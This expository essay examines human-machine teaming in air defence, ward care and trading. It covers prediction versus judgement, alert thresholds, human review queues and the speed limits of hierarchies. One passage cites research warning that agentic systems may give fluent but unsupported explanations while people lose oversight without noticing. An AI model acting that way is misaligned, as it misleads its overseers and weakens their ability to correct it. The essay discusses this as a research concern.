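# Human-machine teaming in high-speed military, healthcare and financial decisions, and the limits of top-down control

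## What a human-machine team is and how decisions were made before

A human-machine team is a group of people and automated systems that share a task and depend on each other's output to finish it. Examples include an air-defence crew working with tracking software, and a bank's fraud analysts working with a model that scores each card payment. The automated part is usually a predictive system, which is software that uses data to estimate something unknown, such as what an object is, whether a patient will deteriorate or where a price will move. In war, medicine and finance, these systems now detect, classify and rank faster than a senior officer, doctor or manager can give an order, and in some settings they also act faster.

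Armies, hospitals and banks have traditionally relied on top-down control, in which information travels up a hierarchy, a senior person decides, and orders travel down. The people who must each agree before anything happens form a chain of approval. The practical question is how much of that chain still has any control once machines make some of the decisions, and what can replace the parts that don't.

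### Three decisions without predictive software

In the summer of 1940, a German raid on southern England first appeared as an echo on the screen of a coastal radar station. An operator read off the range and bearing, guessed the number of aircraft from the look of the echo, and telephoned the figures to a filter room at RAF Fighter Command headquarters. Staff there combined the often conflicting reports from several stations into one track and worked out whether the aircraft were hostile, partly by checking them against known friendly flights. The track then went to a group operations room, where assistants pushed a counter across a map table. The group controller used the table and a board of available squadrons to decide how many to send up and how many to hold back in case the raid was a feint. A sector controller then ordered the pilots to take off and steered them by radio until they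 saw the enemy.

On a hospital ward with paper charts, a nurse took each patient's pulse, temperature, breathing rate and blood pressure every few hours. Suppose one patient's pulse had risen since the morning and he seemed confused. The nurse had to judge whether this was a passing fever or the start of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then persuade her colleagues. She told the nurse in charge, who paged a junior doctor. The junior doctor examined the patient and phoned a senior doctor, perhaps at home. If the senior doctor wanted to move the patient to intensive care, the doctor who ran that unit had to agree, and might have only one bed for two patients who needed it.

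When a pension fund wanted to sell half a million shares in the 1970s, anyone who learned of the order early would lower their bids. The fund's dealer telephoned a broker. The broker's trader considered who had been buying lately and how many shares the market could absorb before the price fell, then either had a colleague on the exchange floor sell in pieces over the afternoon or looked for a single buyer. If the broker's firm wanted to buy the block itself and take on the risk, the head of the desk had to approve.

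All three cases involve the same five steps. *Sensing* collects the readings. *Predicting* infers what nobody can observe directly, such as that the aircraft are hostile, that the patient has sepsis, or that the price will drop if the whole order shows. *Judging what matters* puts a value on the possible outcomes, such as how bad an unopposed raid would be compared with an empty reserve. *Authorising* is the agreement of someone with the power to commit the organisation. *Acting* carries the decision out. Fighter Command did most of these steps in separate rooms. On the ward the steps were less separate, and the nurse, who did all of the sensing and much of the predicting, had almost no power to authorise.

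Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, instead list four steps (data, prediction, judgement and action) and match them to the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) devised by the American military theorist John Boyd. They add that in a real organisation these phases run in parallel with much feedback between them, as they do on the ward. Their list does not separate authorising from judgement. In a hierarchy it should be a separate step, because the person who best understands what is at stake often lacks the authority to approve the decision, and getting approval from the person who has it takes a lot of time.

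### Prediction and judgement

The distinction between predicting and judging what matters comes from economics. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) treats recent progress in AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, which it defines as using known information to generate new information. It defines judgement narrowly, as working out what each action would be worth in each state of the world.

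One example is a card payment that may be fraudulent. If the bank knew the truth, it would approve a legitimate payment and refuse a fraudulent one. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief, and it can't get either from a better fraud model.

In the textbook version of a decision, a person chooses the action x that gives the highest expected value of u(x, θ), where θ is the unknown state of the world and u is the payoff. A prediction sharpens the probabilities of θ, and u is simply given. Agrawal and colleagues drop that last assumption, so that somebody has to discover u, at a cost, for each pairing of action and state. A small model brings out the consequence. There are two states, with probabilities μ and 1 − μ. A safe action always pays S. A risky action pays either R or r, where R > S > r, and before anyone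 has thought the matter through, the chance that it pays R is v in either state. The expected value of the risky action is then

μ[vR + (1 − v)r] + (1 − μ)[vR + (1 − v)r] = vR + (1 − v)r.

The choice no longer depends on μ. Even a perfect forecast of the state would not change it, because the decision-maker does not yet know what either state is worth. Prediction and judgement are complements in this sense, and Agrawal and colleagues find that they remain so as long as judgement is not too difficult.

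In radiology, a program might report that a mass in the liver has a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign and a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant. Someone must still weigh the risk of a needless biopsy against the risk of an untreated cancer, and the 2019 chapter leaves open whether that should be the radiologist or a doctor involved later in the patient's care.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, carry the argument into war. When a good gets cheaper, the things that people use with it become more valuable, as cheap bread raises the demand for butter. Cheap prediction therefore raises the value of good data and clear judgement. War tends to be short of both, and so, they conclude, armies that rely more on AI will depend more on people. Their 2020 paper sorts military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether anyone can define the judgement beforehand:

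- Logistics and administration have plentiful data and clear goals, and suit automation.
- Intelligence and planning have plentiful data but hard judgements. Goldfarb and Lindsay put human-machine teaming here, and they warn that people must work hard to guide and audit the machine.
- Strategy and command have neither good data nor settled goals, which leaves the advantage with people.
- Some targeting combines a clear goal with sparse data. A weapon in this position has exact instructions and poor evidence, and may fire on civilians or on its own side.

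Whether people can specify judgement in advance also affects who holds power. If they can, senior people can decide once for thousands of cases, and control becomes more centralised. Otherwise, whoever is looking at the screen must make a new judgement for each prediction, so junior personnel make decisions that their superiors used to make. Armies that practise mission command, in which superiors set the purpose and limits and subordinates choose the means, are already familiar with this kind of delegation.

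*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, a 2022 article on military command, agrees that people will matter more but doubts that their work will stay clearly separate from the machines'. Boyd thought that a commander's orientation, the mixture of culture, experience and new information used to interpret events, also shapes what the commander observes. If machine analysis supplies much of that interpretation, the human judgement that follows is no longer separate from the machine's contribution.

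*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, a working paper by the same economists (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), also weakens the unqualified claim that human judgement becomes more valuable as the price of prediction falls. The paper's result is theoretical, not a measurement. In its model, a better tool always raises the value of opportunity judgement, the ability to notice that something could be started or improved. It raises the value of payoff judgement, knowing what to do in a given state, only if the user's effort does not fall too far, since a physician with a diagnostic program, for example, puts less effort into diagnosis.

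Neither version accounts for the fact that judgement can become more valuable without people having more time to exercise it. When a missile is seconds away, nobody can weigh outcomes afresh, so people must have built any judgement into the system's settings beforehand.

### Scores and thresholds

The most common of those settings is a threshold. A predictive system for ward patients starts from the records of earlier patients, including which of them deteriorated. A fitting procedure adjusts the system's weights until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. The system then computes a score, such as 0.30, from a new patient's readings. If the scores are well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients who score 0.30 will deteriorate.

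Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system sends an alert or takes an action. Before hospitals used software for this, nurses added up points for abnormal readings on paper and called a doctor when the total reached a set number. Every threshold produces some hits (the system alerts and the patient does deteriorate), some misses (the patient deteriorates without an alert) and some false alarms. The figures below are invented and show how one well-calibrated system performs at three thresholds for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate.

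| Threshold | Alerts | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25 | 15 | 35 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 75 | 30 | 20 | 45 |
| 0.05 | 195 | 42 | 8 | 153 |

Every row uses the same software. To choose between the rows, a hospital needs to know how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Let m be the loss from a miss and c the loss from a false alarm. For a patient with probability p of deteriorating, the expected loss is pm without an alert and (1 − p)c with one, so an alert is worthwhile when p is greater than c/(c + m). If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/5, or 0.20. This matches the table, where c = 1 and m = 4 give total losses of 150, 125 and 185 from top to bottom. If a miss is nineteen times as bad, the best threshold falls to 0.05, and the hospital accepts 153 false alarms to reduce the misses to 8.

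The ratio of m to c is therefore a judgement in the economists' sense, and it enters the machine through the threshold. A false alarm in air defence may be an airliner mistaken for a threat, and in card payments it is an honest customer flagged at a till. The formula assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, which stops being true once staff have had so many that they ignore them.

### In the loop and on the loop

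A system with a *human in the loop* cannot take an action until a person approves it. A system with a *human on the loop* acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Both may run the same software on the same data, but if the person does nothing, whether from distraction, doubt or lack of time, the first system does not act and the second goes ahead. Defence ministries classify autonomous weapons partly by this distinction.

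Long before the current systems, in 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described a finer scale with ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. Around the middle of the scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. One level higher, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. These two levels correspond fairly closely to having a person in the loop and on the loop.

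A single scale doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore proposed in 2000 that designers set a separate level of automation for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. A ward alert is highly automated in the first two and hardly at all in the others, while a card-fraud filter that blocks payments is highly automated in all four. Acquisition, analysis and implementation correspond to three of the five steps: sensing, predicting and acting. Decision selection combines the other two, judging and authorising, so the model cannot separate how well a system recommends from whether it is permitted to act.

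Sheridan did not expect his levels to become so popular, and he remarked on how seriously people had taken them. Critics object that ranking automation by level encourages designers to treat the highest level as the goal and to assume that more automation must mean less human control. Jamieson and Skraaning study how people operate complex industrial plants. In a reply to their fellow researcher David Kaber, they agree with him that models of this type may not describe what operators in complex systems do, and that the models' predictions often fail to match observation. The four functions are still a convenient way to describe what a machine has taken over, but they are a poor guide to how the people around it will behave.

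### What "team" adds to "tool"

The user of a simple tool, such as a hammer, supplies all of the initiative. When a system tracks, ranks or acts while its users are busy with something else, they need it to be more than reliable. Researchers on joint human-robot work, including Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, name three requirements. *Observability* means each party can see enough of the other's actions and state. *Predictability* means each can anticipate the other well enough to plan around it. *Directability* means each can change the other's course during the work. The group controller of 1940 had a fair measure of all three. He could see his squadrons on a board and knew roughly how long they took to climb, and the sector controller could redirect them by radio. Analysts have very little of any of the three when a fraud model returns only "declined".

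Human teams get much of this from shared awareness. Members perceive the same cues, understand them in compatible ways, expect similar things to happen next, and correct one another as they go. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that most research on human-AI teams applied this idea on the assumption that the machine was bounded and its behaviour stable. That assumption still holds reasonably well for many fraud models and missile trackers, but not for agentic systems, which plan and carry out work over many steps. Their course of action emerges during the task, their fluent explanations may have little evidence behind them, and a software update can change their behaviour between jobs. Lou and colleagues argue that, under these conditions, repeated interaction can widen a misunderstanding instead of correcting it, and people can feel that they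 and the machine understand the situation the same way after they have lost oversight of it. The paper is conceptual and sets out a research agenda, so how often this happens is still an open question.

Some researchers would drop the word "team". Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that people rely on when they trust a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers to describe machines as powerful tools, because calling them teammates encourages designers to imitate people and makes it less clear who is responsible for the result. Lou and colleagues keep the word but concede that an agentic system has no equivalent of the shared norms and accountability that limit a human colleague's freedom.

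The objection to the stronger meaning of "team" seems right. An air-defence crew and its software can fairly be called a team because the crew depends on the software for the track and the software depends on the crew for its settings. That dependence does not mean the software can share the blame if the track turns out to be an airliner.

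## Why a chain of approval runs out of time

A chain of approval is useful only if it finishes inside the decision window, the time between the first usable sign of an event and the last moment at which a response still helps. The condition is a sum:

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ < T

Here T is the window and each d is the delay at one step or level of the organisation. The sum includes the time people spend thinking, the time a request sits in an inbox, and the time the action takes once someone orders it.

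The time a ship's crew has to respond to a missile attack can be estimated mostly from geometry. A radar antenna 25 metres above the sea first picks up a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 30 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth hides it until then. If the missile flies at 300 metres a second and the ship wants to hit it at least 6 kilometres away, the missile reaches that point 80 seconds after detection becomes possible. An interceptor flying at 900 metres a second needs about 7 seconds to get there, so the crew has roughly 73 seconds to detect, identify, authorise and launch. If the missile also flies at 900 metres a second, the crew has about 20 seconds.

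Share trading is faster by several orders of magnitude. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, timed races on the London Stock Exchange in which several firms reacted to the same news. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The clinical rows in the table below give rounded textbook values, and doctors disagree about how sharp the limits are, especially in sepsis.

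| Setting | What closes the window | Rough length | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | A faster firm takes the out-of-date price | 5–10 microseconds between winner and first loser | Aquilina and colleagues, London data from 2015 |
| Ship defence | The missile comes too close to intercept | 20–73 seconds for everything up to launch | The calculation above |
| Cardiac arrest | The brain goes without oxygen | A few minutes | Standard resuscitation teaching |
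| Stroke caused by a clot | Brain tissue dies | Damage mounts by the minute; clot-dissolving drugs usually within 4.5 hours | Standard stroke guidance |
| Sepsis | Organs begin to fail | About 1 hour for antibiotics if shock is likely, about 3 if the diagnosis is less certain | International treatment guidance |

The trading figure is a winning margin, which isn't quite a window. A better equivalent is the period in which two firms' messages can both be reactions to the same event, because neither firm has had time to react to the other. In the London data, this period averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500. A person takes around a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light, a thousand times that average.

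So nobody can approve individual trades in such a race. On the ship, one well-prepared person can probably approve a launch, but a chain of several people probably can't. Handovers can also use up much of the time allowed for treating sepsis. On the paper-chart ward, news of the sick patient needed four handovers to reach the head of intensive care. If each takes 20 minutes, the four take 80 minutes, and the hour has passed before anyone treats him.

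### Too many cases for the reviewers

A chain of approval that is quick enough for one case can still fail when many arrive. Suppose an organisation wants a person to review each of 1,000 cases a day, and a proper review takes 30 minutes. That is 500 hours of reviewing a day. Working around the clock without breaks, it would take about 21 people at a time, or 63 people a day in eight-hour shifts.

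Hiring exactly that many would be a mistake. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random at an average rate λ, and one reviewer handles them in order at an average rate μ. Review times also vary at random, most of them short and a few very long. Over the long run, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

W = 1/(μ − λ).

A reviewer who takes 30 minutes per case can handle two an hour (μ = 2). If 21 reviewers working around the clock share 1,000 cases a day, each receives 1.984 an hour (λ), and the average time from a case's arrival to its decision (W) is 63 hours, including the half-hour review.

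| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 99% | 63 hours |
| 22 | 95% | 9.4 hours |
| 25 | 83% | 3 hours |
| 30 | 69% | 1.6 hours |
| 42 | 50% | 1 hour |

Waits grow this long because reviewers cannot save idle time for later. When a burst of cases arrives, it stays in the queue until somebody has time to spare, and reviewers who are busy 99 per cent of the time have almost none. A single queue that feeds whichever reviewer is free helps a great deal, but the average wait with 21 reviewers is still a little over three hours, about seven times the length of the review. The formula also assumes a constant average arrival rate, which is optimistic for most of these settings because casualties and market shocks tend to come all at once.

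The easy solution is to shorten the review. At one minute each, 1,000 cases take under 17 hours of work, so one person on duty at a time can handle them, and each case takes an average of 3.3 minutes including the wait. On paper, a human still approves every action.

The value of that approval depends on what a person can check in a minute. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security outlet, considers someone reviewing a list of targets that software has drawn from masses of signals and imagery. The reviewer can notice a target that looks obviously wrong, which the article counts as a real benefit, but can't confirm that the system's reasoning was sound without redoing the analysis. Reviewers also make mistakes under time pressure. The article concludes that such a review can add the delay of human approval with little of its protection. That seems right where the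 dangerous errors look plausible, but too pessimistic where most errors are obvious.

### What lateness costs

A window with a sharp end is a simplification, because harm usually builds up before the last useful moment. A disturbance that grows at a constant proportional rate r is e^(rτ) times its original size after a delay τ. For example, if malicious software doubles the number of infected machines every ten minutes (r is about 0.069 per minute), there will be eight times as many after a half-hour review and 64 times as many after an hour-long one.

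This also puts a number on the window. If the response team can cope with at most K infected machines and x₀ are infected at the outset, the team must start before

T = ln(K/x₀)/r.

Doubling K adds only ln 2/r, which here is ten minutes. Doubling the response team would therefore gain an organisation no more time than removing one signature that takes ten minutes to get. The exponential model stops fitting well once the disturbance begins to run out of things to spread to, but that happens too late to prevent the damage.

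Plenty of problems get worse much more gently. Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, study a firm that has to estimate something that drifts at random, such as demand for a product. Each period, the true value moves by a random step with variance σᵥ². The firm takes n imperfect readings, each with error variance σₑ², spends d periods combining them, and then uses the answer for k periods until the next one is ready. If it discards old readings, its average squared error is

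σₑ²/n + (d + (k − 1)/2)σᵥ².

In this case each period of delay adds the same amount to the error. Collecting more readings shrinks the first term, but the readings take longer to process, which enlarges the second. Suppose σₑ² is 16, σᵥ² is 1, the firm updates every period, and combining n readings takes log₂n periods. The average error falls from 16 with one reading to 5 with eight or sixteen, then rises. If σᵥ², the variance of the drift, is four times as large, the best number of readings drops to between two and four. On this model, a commander or manager in a fast-moving situation should stop asking for more reports sooner, even when the reports are free.

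Meagher and colleagues find that when managers cost nothing, the best staff size grows steadily as the environment becomes calmer. When managers are paid, small staffs are best in both very calm and very turbulent environments. A few people can keep up when little changes, and when conditions change very quickly, a large staff's work is out of date before anyone can use it.

### How fast a hierarchy can be

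The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz offered an explanation in 1986 for why organisations have chains of approval, which *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) sets out. Suppose each reviewer approves 90 per cent of sound actions and, by mistake, 20 per cent of unsound ones. If two reviewers must agree, and they err independently, 81 per cent of sound actions go through but only 4 per cent of unsound ones. With three, the figures are 73 per cent and 0.8 per cent. If approval from either of two reviewers is enough, they are 99 per cent and 36 per cent. Requiring more approvals therefore blocks more bad actions but also more good ones. This calculation leaves out time. If the system cannot act without approval, a chain that takes too long blocks every action, sound or not.

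Later economists put time into the model. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as information processors of limited capacity, and judged an organisation by how many it needed and how long it took from receiving information to carrying out the decision. His result concerns tasks that people can split up and combine in pieces, such as adding up figures or finding the best of many options. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, describe how his fastest hierarchy works:

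1. Divide N reports equally among P managers. Each reads one report per unit of time, keeping a running result, so after N/P units each has a single result left.
2. Every second manager passes that result to a neighbour, who needs one more unit of time to combine it with their own. Half the managers have now finished.
3. Repeat with those who remain until one person holds the answer. Since the number halves each time, this takes log₂P rounds.

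The minimum delay is therefore N/P + log₂P. With 64 reports, one manager takes 64 units of time, four take 18, sixteen take 8, and thirty-two or sixty-four take 7. Hiring more people cannot reduce the delay below 7 units, because someone still has to combine the managers' results.

In the organisation that achieves this minimum, everyone reads raw reports, including the person at the top, and some junior staff report straight to the top. A conventional pyramid in which 15 managers handle the same 64 reports, with two subordinates to each superior, takes 14 units. A flat organisation with one boss and eight subordinates takes 16. In both, only one level of staff reads at a time, starting with the most junior, while the rest wait.

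In Schulte and Grüner's version, each manager who compares two options has some chance of discarding the better one. They prove that Radner's arrangement, which is faster than the pyramid and the flat organisation, also picks the best option more often than either. This is encouraging, but choosing the best item from a list by comparing pairs is very different from deciding whether to fire a weapon.

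Radner's fastest arrangement suits a single problem. For a stream of problems, the aim may be to finish as many as possible. Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, start from the time it takes a person to absorb what others send, and from the time people save by specialising in one type of information. They show that efficient networks are centralised and that people delegate to subordinates only when they are overloaded. Garicano and Prat compare the two approaches on a problem with four reports:

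| Arrangement | Delay | Total work | Time before the next problem can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Radner (two people) | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Bolton and Dewatripont (three people) | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Bolton and Dewatripont's arrangement handles twice as many problems as one person, but each problem takes just as long. An organisation that adds staff to clear its backlog may therefore not shorten its slowest response. Hospitals and fraud teams often need both short delays and high volume, which call for different structures.

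Neither model includes the age of the information. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) adds it to a model in which a central office divides a resource among n shops whose needs keep changing. If the office does everything itself, it takes 4 + log₂n periods, so for 64 shops its decisions rest on figures 10 periods old. If the shops are grouped into eight divisions of eight, each division divides its own share using figures 7 periods old, but the centre has to wait for the divisions' summaries and uses figures 14 periods old. Local decisions therefore improve while central ones get worse. When conditions change faster, the most economical size of firm falls. A later paper, *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, finds that delegation allows a larger hierarchy, but that in a large enough one the top office's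 contribution is no longer worth having because of accumulated delay and administrative cost.

For armies, this is a fairly precise argument for mission command, because the people closest to events have the freshest information and each level above them has an older picture. But the managers in the economists' model all share the same goal, and none of them withholds approval. Their delays come entirely from reading and combining reports, so the results are best taken as a lower bound on the time a real chain of approval needs.

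### Clocks set by nature and clocks set by rivals

Sepsis progresses at the same rate however fast other hospitals' software is, so a hospital can work to a fixed target. If its chain of approval takes 80 minutes and the patient has 60, it must cut 20 minutes. If it shortens the chain to 40 minutes, it can spend the remaining 20 on a second opinion.

In war and trading, the time available for a decision depends on how fast the other side acts. When one side gets faster, the other has less time, so neither reaches a speed at which it can stop improving. Aquilina and colleagues note that by 2021 traders measured the race in millionths and even billionths of a second, compared with thousandths a decade earlier.

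The races concern what traders call latency arbitrage. Suppose the price of a contract on the main American share index jumps in Chicago. For an instant, the prices other firms have posted for closely related assets, there and elsewhere, are out of date. Fast firms try to trade at those prices, while the firms that posted them try to cancel. Ordinary market data contain only successful attempts, so researchers could see who won but not that there had been a race. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic, including failed attempts, for the 350 largest British companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. The data contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days, according to the NBER summary *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

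The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, there would have been between one and four near-coincidences. The races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume in those shares. Six firms won 82 per cent of them, and the same six also made most of the losing attempts. The average prize was about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races. In about 4 per cent of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the losing one and won only because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

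Aquilina and colleagues estimate that these small prizes add up to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, and calculate that removing the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from one exchange in 2015, so it is much less certain than the London counts, which the 2022 journal version repeats.

Much of this speed has no social value, because the news is public and prices would adjust a few microseconds later anyway. Firms race because exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival, so one order comes first even if every firm sees the news at the same instant with the same equipment. An exchange could instead collect orders over a short interval and match them together in a frequent batch auction, which would make a microsecond's lead worth almost nothing.

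An exchange can do this because it has authority over everyone in the race. Opposing navies have no such authority above them and could only slow down together by treaty, and computer attackers have even less reason to agree to one. The Cipher Brief article cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects a minute by 2028. That projection extrapolates from a very steep decline, and the average includes only flaws that someone attacked. Still, a team that takes a week to approve each repair had ample time in 2021, but its approval now takes longer than the average time to a first attack.

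### Does the person set the pace?

The article generalizes from figures like these to Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It argues that software can make the first two steps almost instant, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed if a person makes the decision. An opponent who automates that decision will be faster by orders of magnitude.

The arithmetic is correct, since a cycle can never be shorter than its slowest unavoidable step, but the person is not always the slowest step. In a hypothetical air strike, it might take 40 minutes to find the target, 20 to interpret the sensor data, 10 to decide and 50 for the aircraft to arrive. Removing the person would save 10 minutes out of 120. If software cut the first two steps to one minute in total, which is roughly what planning tools like those in recent US Air Force experiments are meant to do, the cycle would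 take 61 minutes and the person would account for 16 per cent of it. The person becomes the main delay, at 10 minutes out of 11, only when the action is also nearly instantaneous, as with installing a software repair. The claim is therefore strongest in cyber defence and on financial exchanges, and much weaker wherever something heavy has to move. The article's main example is cyber defence, and its author says that most defence work should keep human decisions.

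"Decide" also covers both judging and authorising, and delays in the two have different remedies. A well-trained person may need only a few seconds to judge, but approval through a long chain usually takes far longer. An organisation can shorten that delay by delegating authority, without handing any decision to a machine.

Some military scholars make a more basic objection, that the OODA loop overrates speed. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* lists critics who find the loop helpful for fighter combat but of little use for managing a nuclear crisis, a civil war or an insurgency, and others who call it unoriginal or pseudoscientific. Its defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders and organisations adapt, not as a tested theory, and that the popular four-step diagram leaves out most of what he had in mind.

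In Boyd's fuller version of the loop, orientation shapes every other step, so "decide" is hard to time separately. An experienced pilot has done much of the deciding before the enemy appears. A faster loop also helps only if the orientation is roughly right. An air-defence crew that has mistaken an airliner for an attacker would do better with a slower loop, because a radio reply might correct them in the extra minute.

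## Why interdependent operations are hard to control from the top

If a senior commander could decide the moment a report arrived, the delays in the chain of approval would disappear. But the added speed would help only a little with finding a suitable order for every situation the units face, or with foreseeing how each unit's actions affect the others.

### Enough responses for the problems

In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control, worked out how much a controller can achieve with a limited set of responses. His law of requisite variety uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty written H and counted in bits. Eight equally likely possibilities amount to 3 bits, two amount to 1 bit, and a certainty to none. If D is the disturbance, R the controller's response and E the outcome, then

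H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

The uncertainty left in the outcome is at least the uncertainty of the disturbance minus the variety of the responses.

In a simple example, an air raid is equally likely to come from any of eight sectors, numbered 0 to 7 clockwise. The outcome is the number of sectors, counted clockwise, from the defending fighters to the raid. A controller who can send the fighters to any sector can always make that number zero. If the only possible orders are "go to sector 0" and "go to sector 4", the best rule still leaves the raid 0, 1, 2 or 3 sectors away, each equally often. The eight possible sectors represent 3 bits of uncertainty, and choosing between two orders can remove only 1, so 2 bits remain however fast the controller gives the orders.

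The proof takes three steps:

1. Knowing the response cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about the outcome, so H(E) ≥ H(E|R).
2. For any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, so H(E|R) = H(D|R).
3. H(D|R) equals H(D) − I(D;R), where I(D;R) is the information that the response carries about the disturbance. This can't exceed H(R).

The third step matters more for a hierarchy than the usual statement of the law. A controller with eight possible orders who is told only "north" or "south" can do no better than a controller with two orders. When summaries leave out the differences between local situations, the top of the hierarchy therefore loses control, however many options it has.

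The second step is an assumption, and often a pessimistic one. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) gives the example of raindrops falling on a large, solid structure, which does not have to respond to each one. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, accordingly count only the differences in the environment that call for different responses. An organisation can thus satisfy the law by making its units sturdier instead of informing its commander better. Even then, satisfying the law is necessary for control but not sufficient, because a controller with enough responses may still choose the wrong ones.

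### What one person can coordinate

Ashby's law does not distinguish between four units that each do something different and four that must move together. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam use thermostats in two rooms to show why the difference matters. If the rooms need heat at different times, the thermostats must be able to switch separately, but if both rooms get cold together, the thermostats must switch together. Similarly, a single national education policy will not suit towns with different needs, but having each city set its own international trade policy would be just as ineffective.

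They therefore measure variety at each scale, and require an organisation to have at least as much as its environment at every one. For units with fixed individual abilities, the amounts at all scales add up to a constant. Take four platoons, each of which can either attack or hold, which is one bit per platoon:

| Arrangement | Bits in actions by 1 or more platoons | By 2 or more | By 3 or more | By all 4 | Sum |
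|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each platoon acts independently | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Two pairs, each acting as one | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| One order for all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A commander who gives the same order to units in four different local situations can concentrate the whole force, but cannot adapt the order to each situation. *The Inherent Instability of Disordered Systems* (2018) argues that central control and hierarchy limit complexity at smaller scales in this way, so a hierarchical organisation cannot function effectively where problems occur at many scales.

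Yaneer Bar-Yam, a physicist who studies complex systems, concluded that if two divisions can coordinate only through their common superior, everything they do jointly has to pass through that person. The organisation's coordinated behaviour can then be no more complex than what one person can take in and direct.

Working faster helps a commander little, as an invented example shows. Suppose every pair of units raises one question an hour that the commander has to settle, and the commander can settle six an hour. Four units form six pairs, so the commander keeps up. But n units form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a commander who works twice as fast can handle only five units, and one who works ten times as fast can handle only eleven.

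This is close to a worst case. Most organisations group the units that affect each other most, let them talk directly, and settle whole classes of questions with standing rules. Bar-Yam's limit applies when a person without much help has to coordinate each case afresh. The limit is also hard to apply precisely, because nobody knows how to measure the complexity of a military campaign or a hospital in bits.

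### Local knowledge and tight coupling

Much information never reaches the top. The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), pointed to knowledge of particular times and places, such as that of a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo steamers that would otherwise sail empty. Central planners work from statistics, which lose such local detail because they add unlike things together. Hayek preferred to rely on prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without needing to know why.

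Hayek was arguing against central economic planning, long before sensors were cheap. Databases now hold much of the information he thought no statistician could collect. But a central system can't use a nurse's sense that a patient isn't himself until someone records it, and by then it may be an hour old.

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied what happens when local actions affect one another. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he looked for systems with two properties. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, in which a change in one part reaches others quickly, with little slack to absorb it.

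A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so central control suits it. A university has complicated interactions but plenty of slack, so departments can sort out surprises for themselves. A nuclear plant is both tightly coupled and complicated. Its operators need freedom to investigate a surprise, but they have so little time that they also need to follow rehearsed orders at once. Perrow concluded that neither central nor local control could fully meet both needs, and that serious accidents in such systems were therefore inevitable.

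A short calculation shows why people inside a tightly coupled system may not notice the danger. If each disturbance sets off q further disturbances on average, and q is below 1, the total is

1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q).

If each unit passes on, on average, q disturbances for every one it receives, a single initial disturbance leads to a total of 2 when q is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. A unit with a q of 0.99 looks much like one with a q of 0.9, but a system made up of such units has ten times as many disturbances.

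Researchers at Berkeley who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control objected that some organisations of this type have very few accidents. On a flight deck, rank counts for less as the pace rises, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable looks too strong. But carrier crews keep accidents rare through constant training and many overlapping checks, a form of slack that organisations tend to remove when they are under pressure to save money.

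### The crash of 6 May 2010

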